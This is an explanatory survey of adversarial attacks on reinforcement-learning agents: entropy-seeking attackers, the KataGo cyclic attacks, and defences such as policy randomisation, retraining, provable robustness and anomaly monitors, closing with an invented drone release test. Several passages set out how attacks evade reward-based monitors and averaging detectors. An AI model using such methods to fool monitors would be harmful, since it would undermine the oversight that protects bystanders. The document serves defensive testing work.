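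In a larger example, the agent crossed four 20-by-20 regions joined by bridges. The best policy varied the agent's moves only among directions that led towards the target, and the observer saw 82 moves per trip on average. However, the agent always left a region by the same bridge, so an observer interested only in bridges could predict its choice easily. A penalty for this made the agent vary its bridges, but it also raised the number of observed moves to 98 per trip and the total information by 18%.

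Savas, Ornik and colleagues (2018), in *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, set out to make whole paths unpredictable instead. Their agent must complete a task, such as visiting region A and then region B, with at least a given probability. Among the policies that do so, they choose the one with the highest total entropy:

$$H = \sum_s x_s L(s)$$

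Here $L(s)$ is the entropy of the next state after $s$. The problem is convex, so a computer can solve it efficiently for environments of moderate size.

To make its route as unpredictable as possible, an agent sometimes has to favour one action over another. Suppose one action leads straight to the target and the other leads to a choice between two routes. An agent that chooses evenly each time takes the three routes with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, for an entropy of 1.04 nats. If it instead takes the branching action two-thirds of the time, all three routes are equally likely and the entropy is 1.10 nats.

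Maximising entropy can also make an agent linger. If an agent waits in a state and leaves with probability $\delta$ at each step, the total entropy is 1.39 nats at $\delta = 0.5$, 3.25 at 0.1 and 5.60 at 0.01. The total grows without limit as $\delta$ shrinks, so the designer has to cap the length of the trip. Karabag and colleagues found that under a loose cap, the maximum-entropy agent wandered so much that the observer learned its policy, even though its paths were hard to predict.

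The formula for $H$ is also nearly the attacker's objective. Both add up the victim's entropy over the states visited during play, but the attacker discounts later states and uses the entropy of actions instead of next states. These two entropies are equal if each action leads with certainty to a different state. A developer who trains an agent this way is therefore maximising, within the limits of the task, almost the same quantity that the attacker will later try to raise.

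### Spoiling the copy

A different approach accepts that the observer will collect plenty of data and tries to make the resulting copy useless. Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2020), in *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles*, train several policies that can each do the task. The agent picks one at random before each trip and follows it to the end. An observer who doesn't know which policy is in use will learn a blend:

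$$\pi_o(a \mid s) = \sum_i p(i \mid s)\, \pi_i(a \mid s)$$

where $p(i \mid s)$ is the probability that policy $i$ is in use, given that the agent is in state $s$. A copy of this blend effectively switches between policies at every step, and so may keep undoing its own progress. If one policy goes round an obstacle on the left and the other on the right, the copy may go back and forth in front of it. Training maximises the return of the real agent minus $\beta$ times the return of the copy.

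They tested this with two policies on a 10-by-10 grid where each step gives a reward of -1. An optimal agent's average return is -9. The protected agent's was -16.24, and a copy trained on a million of its steps got -44.27. For comparison, they stopped training ordinary policies once these performed about as well as the protected agent. Copies of those policies did as well as the originals, so the protection came from the conflict between the two policies. The protected agent took about seven more steps per trip than an optimal one.

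More data of the same kind would not help this observer, because even with unlimited data it would still learn the blend. But an observer with a memory can use the start of a trip to work out which policy is in use. When Zhan and colleagues trained an agent against such an observer in preliminary tests, the agent and its copy either both did well or both did badly. They accept that a capable enough observer should be able to imitate any policy.

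The ensemble would mislead an entropy attacker about where the agent is uncertain. Suppose that in a given state one policy always goes left and the other always goes right. The agent is never uncertain there, but an attacker that pools the agent's actions over many visits will record an entropy of 0.69 nats and steer towards that state. The developer controls where the policies disagree, and so could in principle lure the attacker to harmless states. Zhan's training instead places disagreements where they hurt a copy most, and nobody appears to have tested how an entropy attacker would respond to them.

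More recent anti-imitation methods do less to protect a deployed agent's behaviour. *Benchmarking Without Teaching* (2026) adds noise to published robot recordings so that others can use them to evaluate a model but not to train one. Someone who watches the robot itself sees no noise. *Decision Uncertainty-Oriented Watermarking (DUOW)* (2026) hides a signature in the decisions of an agent that assigns tasks to other agents, so that the owner can identify a copy. The signature might help in a dispute over ownership, but it does not stop anyone from copying or studying the agent.

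### Why hiding the policy does not stop the attack

The entropy attacker steers by differences. It needs some states where the victim's entropy is higher than in others, and legal moves that lead to them. If the victim's entropy is the same number, $h$, in every state, then a game with $n$ moves to go is worth

$$h \, \frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}$$

to the attacker, whichever states it passes through. The attacker can only gain by prolonging the game, and at the discount factor of 0.5 that Fujimoto and colleagues used, even this hardly matters. Ten more moves are worth $1.998h$ and an endless game $2h$.

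Equal entropy is difficult to arrange, however. A player with only one legal move has zero entropy, so in a game with forced moves, entropy can be equal across states only if it is zero in all of them. Even where every state offers a choice, the victim must act as randomly in critical states as in safe ones. A self-driving car would have to act as randomly when a pedestrian is in its path as when it is choosing a lane on an empty road. Even if entropy were equal, an attacker that estimated it by counting actions would still find differences, because its estimates are lower for states it has rarely visited.

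A deterministic victim also has equal entropy in every state, without losing performance, so an attacker that counts actions gets no signal to guide it. But it is the easiest victim to copy, because one visit to a state reveals what it will always do there, and a copy makes other attacks possible. Determinism might also fail to protect against a more sophisticated entropy attacker that fits a smooth model to the victim's actions. The model will be least certain near the boundaries where the victim switches from one action to another. The victim's action values are often nearly tied in those states, so the model's uncertainty can reveal the near-ties that determinism was hiding.

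Another option is to randomise only between equally good actions. The victim loses no reward by doing this, and an attacker that seeks high entropy will lead it towards states where all actions are equally good. But an observer can then infer from the pattern of randomness which choices matter. The observer learns less about the reward than from a maximum-entropy policy, because the pattern shows which actions are best but not how much worse the others are. An opponent who can tamper with the victim's sensors could also use the low-entropy states to choose when to attack, as in Lin's attack on Atari agents.

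### What randomness costs

Suppose the victim has two actions in every state, and taking the worse one lowers its total reward from then on by 0.2. If it picks at random 10% of the time, it takes the worse action in half of those cases, or 5% of the time overall. It loses $0.05 \times 0.2 = 0.01$ per step on average. Over a hundred steps this adds up to 1, the value of a win in the earlier board-game example.

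The table shows what the victim gains from this. The last two columns give roughly how many times an observer must see a state before its estimate is typically within 0.05 of the true value. The first of these columns is for the probability of an action, and the second is for the entropy in nats.

| Share of choices made at random | Loss per step | Entropy (nats) | Observations to learn the probability | Observations to learn the entropy |
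|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.20 | 19 | 165 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.56 | 75 | 90 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.69 | 100 | 18 |

With two actions, complete randomness makes a policy as hard as possible to infer. Compared with 10% randomness, it makes the action probabilities about five times as hard to learn, but the entropy about nine times as easy, because entropy barely changes when the probabilities are close to even. If the true split is 50–50 and the observer estimates 55–45, its entropy estimate is off by only 0.005 nats. The comparison can change when there are many actions. With twenty equally likely moves, an observer estimating entropy from action counts would need about 190 observations to bring its average underestimate down to 0.05 nats.

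A little randomness is also poor protection against copying. An observer can make a copy that performs well without knowing the exact probabilities, by using the action it has seen most often in each state. With 10% random choices, five observations of a state identify the better action 99.9% of the time. The copy does not randomise, so it outperforms the original by nearly 0.01 per step.

### The patient observer

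One objection is that hiding a fixed policy only delays the observer. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so four times as many observations halve it, however random the policy is. If every vehicle in a fleet runs the same policy, an observer can pool its observations of all of them. Zhan's observer with a memory and Cao's observer that learns between trips suggest that a defence designed for a simple observer may fail against a better one.

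Delaying the attacker can still be worth some sacrifice, because encounters with a real victim are risky and use up the attacker's resources. Suppose each observation has a 1% chance of being noticed. An attacker that needs 19 observations of a state has an 83% chance of finishing undetected, while one that needs 100 has a 37% chance. If a developer replaces the policy before the attacker has finished, much of the collected data also becomes useless.

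The delay a developer gets depends on what the opponent is trying to learn. In the same two-action example, complete randomness lowers a copier's chance of finishing unnoticed from 83% to 37% but raises an entropy attacker's chance from 19% to 83%, so a developer worried about both has to choose which one to slow down.

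## Testing and protecting an agent before deployment

Hiding a policy at best delays an attacker, so developers also need to know how an agent performs under attack. Fujimoto and colleagues propose using reward-free attackers as test opponents, never keeping an agent static, and training several policies to switch between, but they did not test these defences. The best evidence comes from the board game Go, where researchers have repeatedly attacked a program, defended it and attacked it again. Their attackers learned from wins and losses, so they had more information than a reward-free attacker does.

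### Attackers as test opponents

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo combines a neural network with a search that looks ahead, and it plays better when it searches more positions per move (its "visits"). The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights.

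The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result was still open, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

A second attacker, trained against this patched version, found a different weakness. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. This "cyclic" attack won 95.7% of games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. Training the attacker took 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. Amateur players can beat both attackers, so neither beats KataGo by being good at Go.

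This strongly supports the first proposal, because a trained attacker found weaknesses that years of ordinary use had not revealed. KataGo had been public since 2019 and professionals used it, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before.

A failed attack is much weaker evidence of robustness than a successful one is of vulnerability. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) spent nine rounds alternately training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. Three of the intermediate victims resisted the attackers trained to beat them fairly well, but the final attacker beat all three, even when they used a lot of search. The researchers concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training and that these three victims were no more robust than the final victim. A tester who had stopped at one of those rounds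 would have approved a vulnerable agent.

Testers can reduce this risk by training several attackers from different starting points. They can also search for failures without training an attacker. MADRID, a method in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), uses quality-diversity search to look for situations in which an agent plays badly, keeping the worst failure found so far in each of many kinds of situation. It needs no gradients and works with any type of agent. However, no opponent may be able to bring about some of the situations it finds, so testers still have to check whether legal moves lead to them.

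Developers should test an agent against more than the entropy attacker. They have the victim's reward, weights and a simulator, so they can train stronger attackers. The entropy attacker is useful for estimating what an outsider with little information could do.

### What happened to the defences in Go

After Wang's team published the cyclic attack, KataGo's developer set 0.08% of its training games to start from positions where the attack was under way. Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo that had more of this training, their own nine-round defence, and a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. The visits in the table are the victim's. The cyclic attacker won 97% of games against a victim with no defence at 4,096 visits.

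| Defence | Wins for the attack it was meant to stop | Wins for a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Rule against early passing | 0 of 1,000 games | 95.7% at 4,096 visits |
| Training on cyclic positions, up to May 2023 | 0 of 50 games at 32 visits | 47% at 4,096 visits |
| More of the same training, up to December 2023 | 0% | 65% at 4,096 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent | 81% at 512 visits; another attacker won 42% at 65,536 |
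| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

Every defence nearly eliminated the known attack, but the defended programs all lost often to new attacks. The new attackers also took fairly little compute to train. The one that won 81% of games against the nine-round victim used less than 5% of that victim's training compute.

Most of the new attacks still captured a ring of stones, as the old one did, but the ring was larger or the stones inside it had a different shape. Humans find these variations about equally easy to handle. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a LessWrong post about this research, KataGo's developer doubted that the particular variant an attacker finds is very significant. KataGo had learned to handle the examples in its training without learning the general danger. Patching an agent against one attack is therefore likely to leave it vulnerable to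 similar ones.

One new attack worked differently, getting the December 2023 version to give away two stones at a bad moment. It won 91% of games at 512 visits but was less effective against deeper search.

More search also helped against the cyclic attack, but the original attacker still won 72% of games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. A search of that size takes over an hour on a powerful home computer, which is too long for a system that must act quickly, such as a car deciding whether to brake.

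### Keeping the agent changing

The second proposal relies on the attacker's tally of actions going out of date when the victim's policy changes, but a victim can change a great deal and keep the same weakness. Wang and colleagues tried the cyclic attacker on a version of KataGo from about a quarter of the way through its training, with the rule against early passing added. The attack worked well on that version too, so the weakness had survived the remaining three-quarters of the training. It did not work well on a much earlier version. More training of the same kind is therefore a poor defence, even if it makes the agent stronger.

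Training aimed at the attack does better, at least for a time. The cyclic attacker needed 1,155 GPU-days, about half as much as its original training, to recover from KataGo's first round of such training, and it still won less than half its games. Wang and colleagues think that much more of this training might eventually mean that exploiting KataGo takes too much computing power. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. A developer who sees each new attack early and responds quickly could therefore stay ahead of an attacker with similar resources, but seeing attacks early is difficult.

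Retraining can fit the victim so closely to one attacker that it does worse against others, as Gleave and colleagues found with their simulated robots. Tseng's team guarded against this by playing only 18% of training games against the attacker and the rest as ordinary self-play.

Each new version also needs its own safety checks. If each weekly update has a 1% chance of introducing a serious fault that the checks miss, the chance of at least one such fault in a year is 41%. An agent that keeps learning while in service is riskier still, because there is no finished version to check. It also learns from whatever its opponents do, which gives an attacker a way to influence its training.

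A reasonable compromise is to keep the deployed agent fixed, retrain a copy and test each new version before release. This loses some of the protection Fujimoto and colleagues intended, because an attacker can study each version until the next one replaces it.

### Switching between policies

The third proposal is to train policies with different learning algorithms and switch between them "when appropriate". The Go results suggest that this would help against an attacker that had trained against only one of the policies. Without further training, the cyclic attacker won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero, another superhuman Go program. If a player picked KataGo or Leela Zero at random before each game, an attacker that won 97% of games against one and 6% against the other would win about 52% overall.

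The benefit shrinks once the attacker adapts. The cyclic weakness affects at least six Go programs, and changing the type of neural network did not remove it. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program only meets an opponent with the same blind spots. Policies with different architectures may therefore lose to the same attack if they were trained in the same way. A developer should test for this by training an attacker against each policy and running it against all the others.

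An attacker can also train against the whole set of policies. If the agent picks one at random before each game, the attacker can learn to work out from the opening moves which one it is facing. Zhan's observer with a memory did something similar.

*Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (2024) offers a more precise rule for switching. Its method, PROTECTED, trains a set of policies and drops any that another policy in the set beats against every attack. After deployment, it weights the policies and adjusts the weights according to how well the agent is doing. The aim is low regret, which means doing nearly as well as the best single policy in the set would have done. This avoids the lower performance that comes from always playing for the worst case when attacks are weak or rare. But if every policy in the set loses to an attack, the agent can have low regret and still lose. The method also needs time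 to adjust, and it addresses attackers that interfere with what the agent observes.

An agent that switches between several policies needs several times as much testing as an agent with one. The developer also has to test the switching rule, because an attacker may learn to trigger a switch to the weakest policy.

### Defences with proofs

A proof of robustness could end the cycle of patch and attack by covering every possible attacker, including those nobody has trained. It would cover reward-free attackers because an attacker that maximises the victim's policy entropy cannot lower the victim's return by more than the worst possible attacker can.

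Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, prove a result of this kind. Their attacker controls another agent only part of the time. At each step the agent follows the attacker's policy with probability $\epsilon$, the attack budget, and its normal policy otherwise. The victim's goal is

$$\max_{\pi_{\text{vic}}} \; \min_{\pi_{\text{att}}} \; V\big(\pi_{\text{vic}},\, (1-\epsilon)\,\pi_{\text{normal}} + \epsilon\,\pi_{\text{att}}\big)$$

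that is, the highest return it can guarantee against the worst attacker with that budget. Training both sides at the same speed may go round in circles, as each keeps adapting to the other's latest move. The remedy is to let the attacker learn much faster, so that the victim always trains against something close to the worst attack on its current policy. Training then brings the victim, on average, as close as desired to the most robust policy.

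The proof requires a separate set of probabilities for every state, so it does not apply to neural networks. It also assumes one attacker, and that the developer knows the attack budget and the other agent's normal policy. The number of training steps grows with the number of states, so a game like Breakthrough would take too many. If the attacker has a winning strategy, even the most robust victim loses to it.

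The same paper limits how much damage a given budget can do. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the victim's value changes by at most

$$\frac{2\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.2$, this limit is 40, which is useless because the victim's total return can never exceed 10. The limit becomes informative only when the attacker has control less than 5% of the time.

In experiments with sumo-wrestling robots, where the proof does not apply, the two-speed method produced victims that were harder to exploit than those from self-play or ordinary adversarial training. The researchers measured this by training new attackers against them, so the evidence is the same kind as in Go.

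McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, treat defence as a game in which the victim commits to a policy and the attacker then picks its best response. They show that an attacker can find its best attack on a fixed victim in time polynomial in the size of the environment, but that finding even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard if the attacker can alter observations. An efficient method for finding such a defence in the general case is therefore unlikely to exist.

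Without such attacks, the victim can in many cases efficiently compute the best defence that depends only on its current observation. This is encouraging for agents whose opponents are limited to legal moves. A move in a board game, for example, changes the state before the victim acts, which is one of the kinds of interference allowed in these cases. But "efficiently" is again relative to the number of states, which is enormous in most board games and infinite in driving.

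PROTECTED and these two defences all need a description of what the attacker can do. Peng and colleagues cite another provable defence, PATROL, but it is for two-player games, so it does not cover a junction with several cars.

### Spotting a hostile opponent

If an agent could detect an attack in progress, it could slow down, call for help or change its policy. An obvious warning sign would be a fall in the agent's estimate of how well it is doing. In Go this sign came too late. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of a game against the cyclic attacker, and often did not show that it was losing until one move before the capture.

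Another approach is to watch the opponent. *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (2025) does this for teams of robots that spread out over an area. Its method uses a model of normal behaviour to assign a probability to each of a robot's movements, and flags the robot when the average log-probability falls below a threshold. It caught one aggressive type of antagonist 88% of the time, or 96% excluding antagonists that did no harm. A "sneaky" type was harder to catch, as was a robot that started in a good position and could do damage with normal-looking movements.

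Averaging also lets an antagonist offset suspicious movements with later normal ones. Suppose normal movements score −1, suspicious ones −5, and the threshold is −2. After five suspicious movements the average is −5, but fifteen normal ones bring it back to −2. A monitor that records the worst recent stretch would not have this problem.

Monitors that run continuously accumulate false alarms. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, repeated on fresh data every hour, has a 71% chance of at least one false alarm in a day. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) presents tests that stay valid however long they run and whenever someone looks at the result. One version checks whether agents are following a specified policy in an environment whose state changes. This suits a fleet whose members should all behave in a known way, but not strangers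 on the road, who have no specified policy.

In *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (2024), the agent keeps a prepared reply to each of a fixed set of opponent policies and changes its reply when it detects that the opponent has switched from one to another. The set will not include a new policy found by an attacker trained to look for one.

Attackers can also learn to look normal. In Liu and Chakraborty's sumo experiments, an attacker with control 20% of the time won as often as the full-control attacker they chose for comparison, but changed the victim's observations much less. Fujimoto's attacker had no such constraint, so its behaviour may be easy to spot, although a monitor could not detect it while it is only watching the victim.

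An attacker can exploit even a reliable alarm. If a delivery drone lands whenever it detects a suspicious neighbour, an attacker can stop its deliveries just by acting suspiciously.

### From board games to roads, drones and power grids

Fujimoto's attacker observed a million victim actions. A vehicle that makes ten decisions a second produces that many in about 28 hours, so weekly updates would leave each version in service for six times as long as it takes to collect them. An attacker watching a hundred identical vehicles at once could collect a million actions in 17 minutes.

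These figures make the attack look easier than it is, because successive decisions are often made in nearly the same situation. A car waiting a minute at a red light makes 600 such decisions. If the situation changes meaningfully every five seconds, 28 hours cover only 20,000 situations, and few of those will recur exactly. The attacker therefore has to fit a model of the victim's behaviour instead of counting its actions in each situation. The attacker can also see a car turn but not what its sensors detected or where it is heading, so it may mistake differences in behaviour caused by those hidden conditions for uncertainty.

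Exploration is harder still, because the attacker has to interfere with the victim. At ten steps a second, collecting the 100,000 transitions used in the published attack would take about 2.8 hours of interference, or 333 encounters of 30 seconds each. If each encounter has a 1% chance of leading to a report, the attacker has about a 4% chance of completing them all without being reported. This estimate leaves out the earlier stage in which the attacker learns how to explore.

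An attacker who can buy the same product, or train against a good copy, avoids most of these problems by practising in private. The attacker may not need a program to carry out the attack. A Go expert on Wang's team learned the cyclic attack by studying the attacking program's games, then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. If many vehicles share one policy, anyone who finds a weakness in one vehicle can exploit it in the others and describe it to other people.

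In 2023 the activist group Safe Street Rebel stopped driverless taxis in San Francisco without any machine learning, by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. Like a reward-free attacker, the activists used only actions the environment allows and didn't need to know the cars' reward. But they relied on the cars responding the same way every time, which is low-entropy behaviour, and didn't need to learn where the cars were uncertain. Someone who steps in front of a car to make it brake exploits the same predictability. A test that included only entropy attackers could miss the simplest and most likely form of interference.

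Learned policies could also control infrastructure. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, list voltage control in power grids, traffic signals and drone swarms among the uses for cooperating agents. An outsider might disturb such systems through legal moves, such as switching a large electrical load on and off or driving round a block repeatedly, but would usually see little of the system and have little effect on it. The greater danger probably comes from someone who controls one of the agents or the data the agents receive.

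### Harm that the reward does not show

Zhu and colleagues studied teams of agents that maximise a reward while keeping a "safety cost" below a limit. Their attacker has white-box access and slightly alters what some agents observe. It tries to raise the safety cost without lowering the reward, so that anyone monitoring only the reward would not notice the attack.

The table gives results for a simulated robot-hand task with six agents, three of them under the version of the attack that targets safety cost directly. Each row is a different training algorithm.

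| Victim's algorithm | Reward, normal → attacked | Safety cost, normal → attacked | Safety cost under random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 526 → 538 | 66 → 130 | 129 |
| MAPPO-Lag | 619 → 627 | 0 → 21 | 0 |
| WCMASAC | 633 → 635 | 7 → 26 | 8 |
| HASAC-Lag | 543 → 552 | 27 → 47 | 47 |

The safety cost rose sharply in every case, while the average reward did not fall and its small rises were well within the variation between episodes. For MACPO and HASAC-Lag, random noise harmed safety as much as the attack did. But the noise also cut their rewards by 29 and 41 points, which a reward monitor might have caught, so the attack's advantage over noise in these two cases was that it was harder to detect.

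Fujimoto's attacker cannot alter observations, and nobody appears to have measured its effect on safety cost, but the same gap between reward and safety could still arise. A drone rewarded for prompt delivery might respond to an intruder by flying lower over a crowd and still arrive on time. Testers therefore need to record dangerous events separately from the return. Zhu and colleagues similarly suggest comparing the safety cost that deployed agents predict with the cost that actually occurs.

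They also argue that safety rules can make agents more predictable and therefore easier to target. If so, lowering an agent's entropy would protect it from an attacker that tries to maximise that entropy, but expose it to one that exploits predictable behaviour.

### A test procedure for a release decision

A developer can combine these lessons into a fixed procedure, settling the first six steps before seeing any results:

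1. **Access.** Describe the opponent. State what it can see, whether it can tell if the agent succeeds, and what it can do.
2. **Interaction budget.** Set how long the opponent can watch the agent, how many encounters it can have, and whether it can practise on a copy. Include a second, much larger budget to see how quickly the harm grows.
3. **Attackers.** Run the entropy attacker, the best attacker available for the stated access, and one trained with full access to the reward and simulator. Train each several times from different starting points.
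4. **Controls.** Run the same test with no opponent, with one that acts at random, and with simple scripted nuisances. Train one attacker on shuffled entropy scores.
5. **Harm measures.** Record the average return, dangerous events and effects on bystanders, and measure the victim's entropy to check whether the attack works as intended.
6. **Pass threshold.** Set a limit for each kind of harm. A good result on one cannot make up for a bad result on another.
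7. **Repeat.** After any change to the agent, rerun the old attackers and train new ones.

The rarer an event must be, the more trials a tester needs to show it. To show with 95% confidence that an event happens less than once in 1,000 flights, the tester needs 2,995 flights in which it never happens. If the tester picks the most harmful of several attackers, they should measure that attacker again on new flights, because its first result will overstate the harm partly by luck.

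Here is the procedure for the Kestrel, a delivery drone. The drone, its opponent and all the limits and results are invented.

| Step | The Kestrel |
|---|---|
| Access | Someone flies a hobby drone near the route. They can see the Kestrel move and whether the parcel arrives, but cannot touch its software or sensors |
| Interaction budget | 28 hours of watching and 333 encounters of 30 seconds, then unlimited practice on a copy trained from the recordings; a second test allows ten times as much of both |
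| Attackers | Entropy; IMAP with policy coverage; a full-access attacker trained on the negative of the Kestrel's reward. Ten of each |
| Controls | No intruder; one flying at random; one hovering over the landing site; an attacker trained on shuffled entropy scores |
| Harm measures | Collisions, flights within 5 metres of a person, abandoned deliveries, average return and policy entropy |
| Pass threshold | No collisions in 2,995 simulated flights, and no more than 5% of deliveries abandoned, against the worst attacker of each type and every control |
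| Results | No collisions. Abandoned deliveries: 1% with no intruder, 2% with a random one, 12% with a hovering one, 11% with the entropy attacker, 10% with shuffled scores, 14% with IMAP and 19% with full access |
| Decision | Do not release |

The Kestrel fails for a reason other than its uncertainty. The entropy attacker did no better than a drone that hovered over the landing site, and shuffling the attacker's scores made little difference. The developer should fix the landing procedure, perhaps by adding a second landing site. Every attacker should then be retrained from scratch, because rerunning only the old ones would repeat the mistake that made the patched versions of KataGo look safe.

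If the next version passes, the developer will know that these attackers, at these budgets, caused no more than the permitted harm in simulation. A longer attack, a second intruder or an opponent who can jam the Kestrel's navigation could still succeed. A better attacker with the same access could also succeed, as happened repeatedly in Go.
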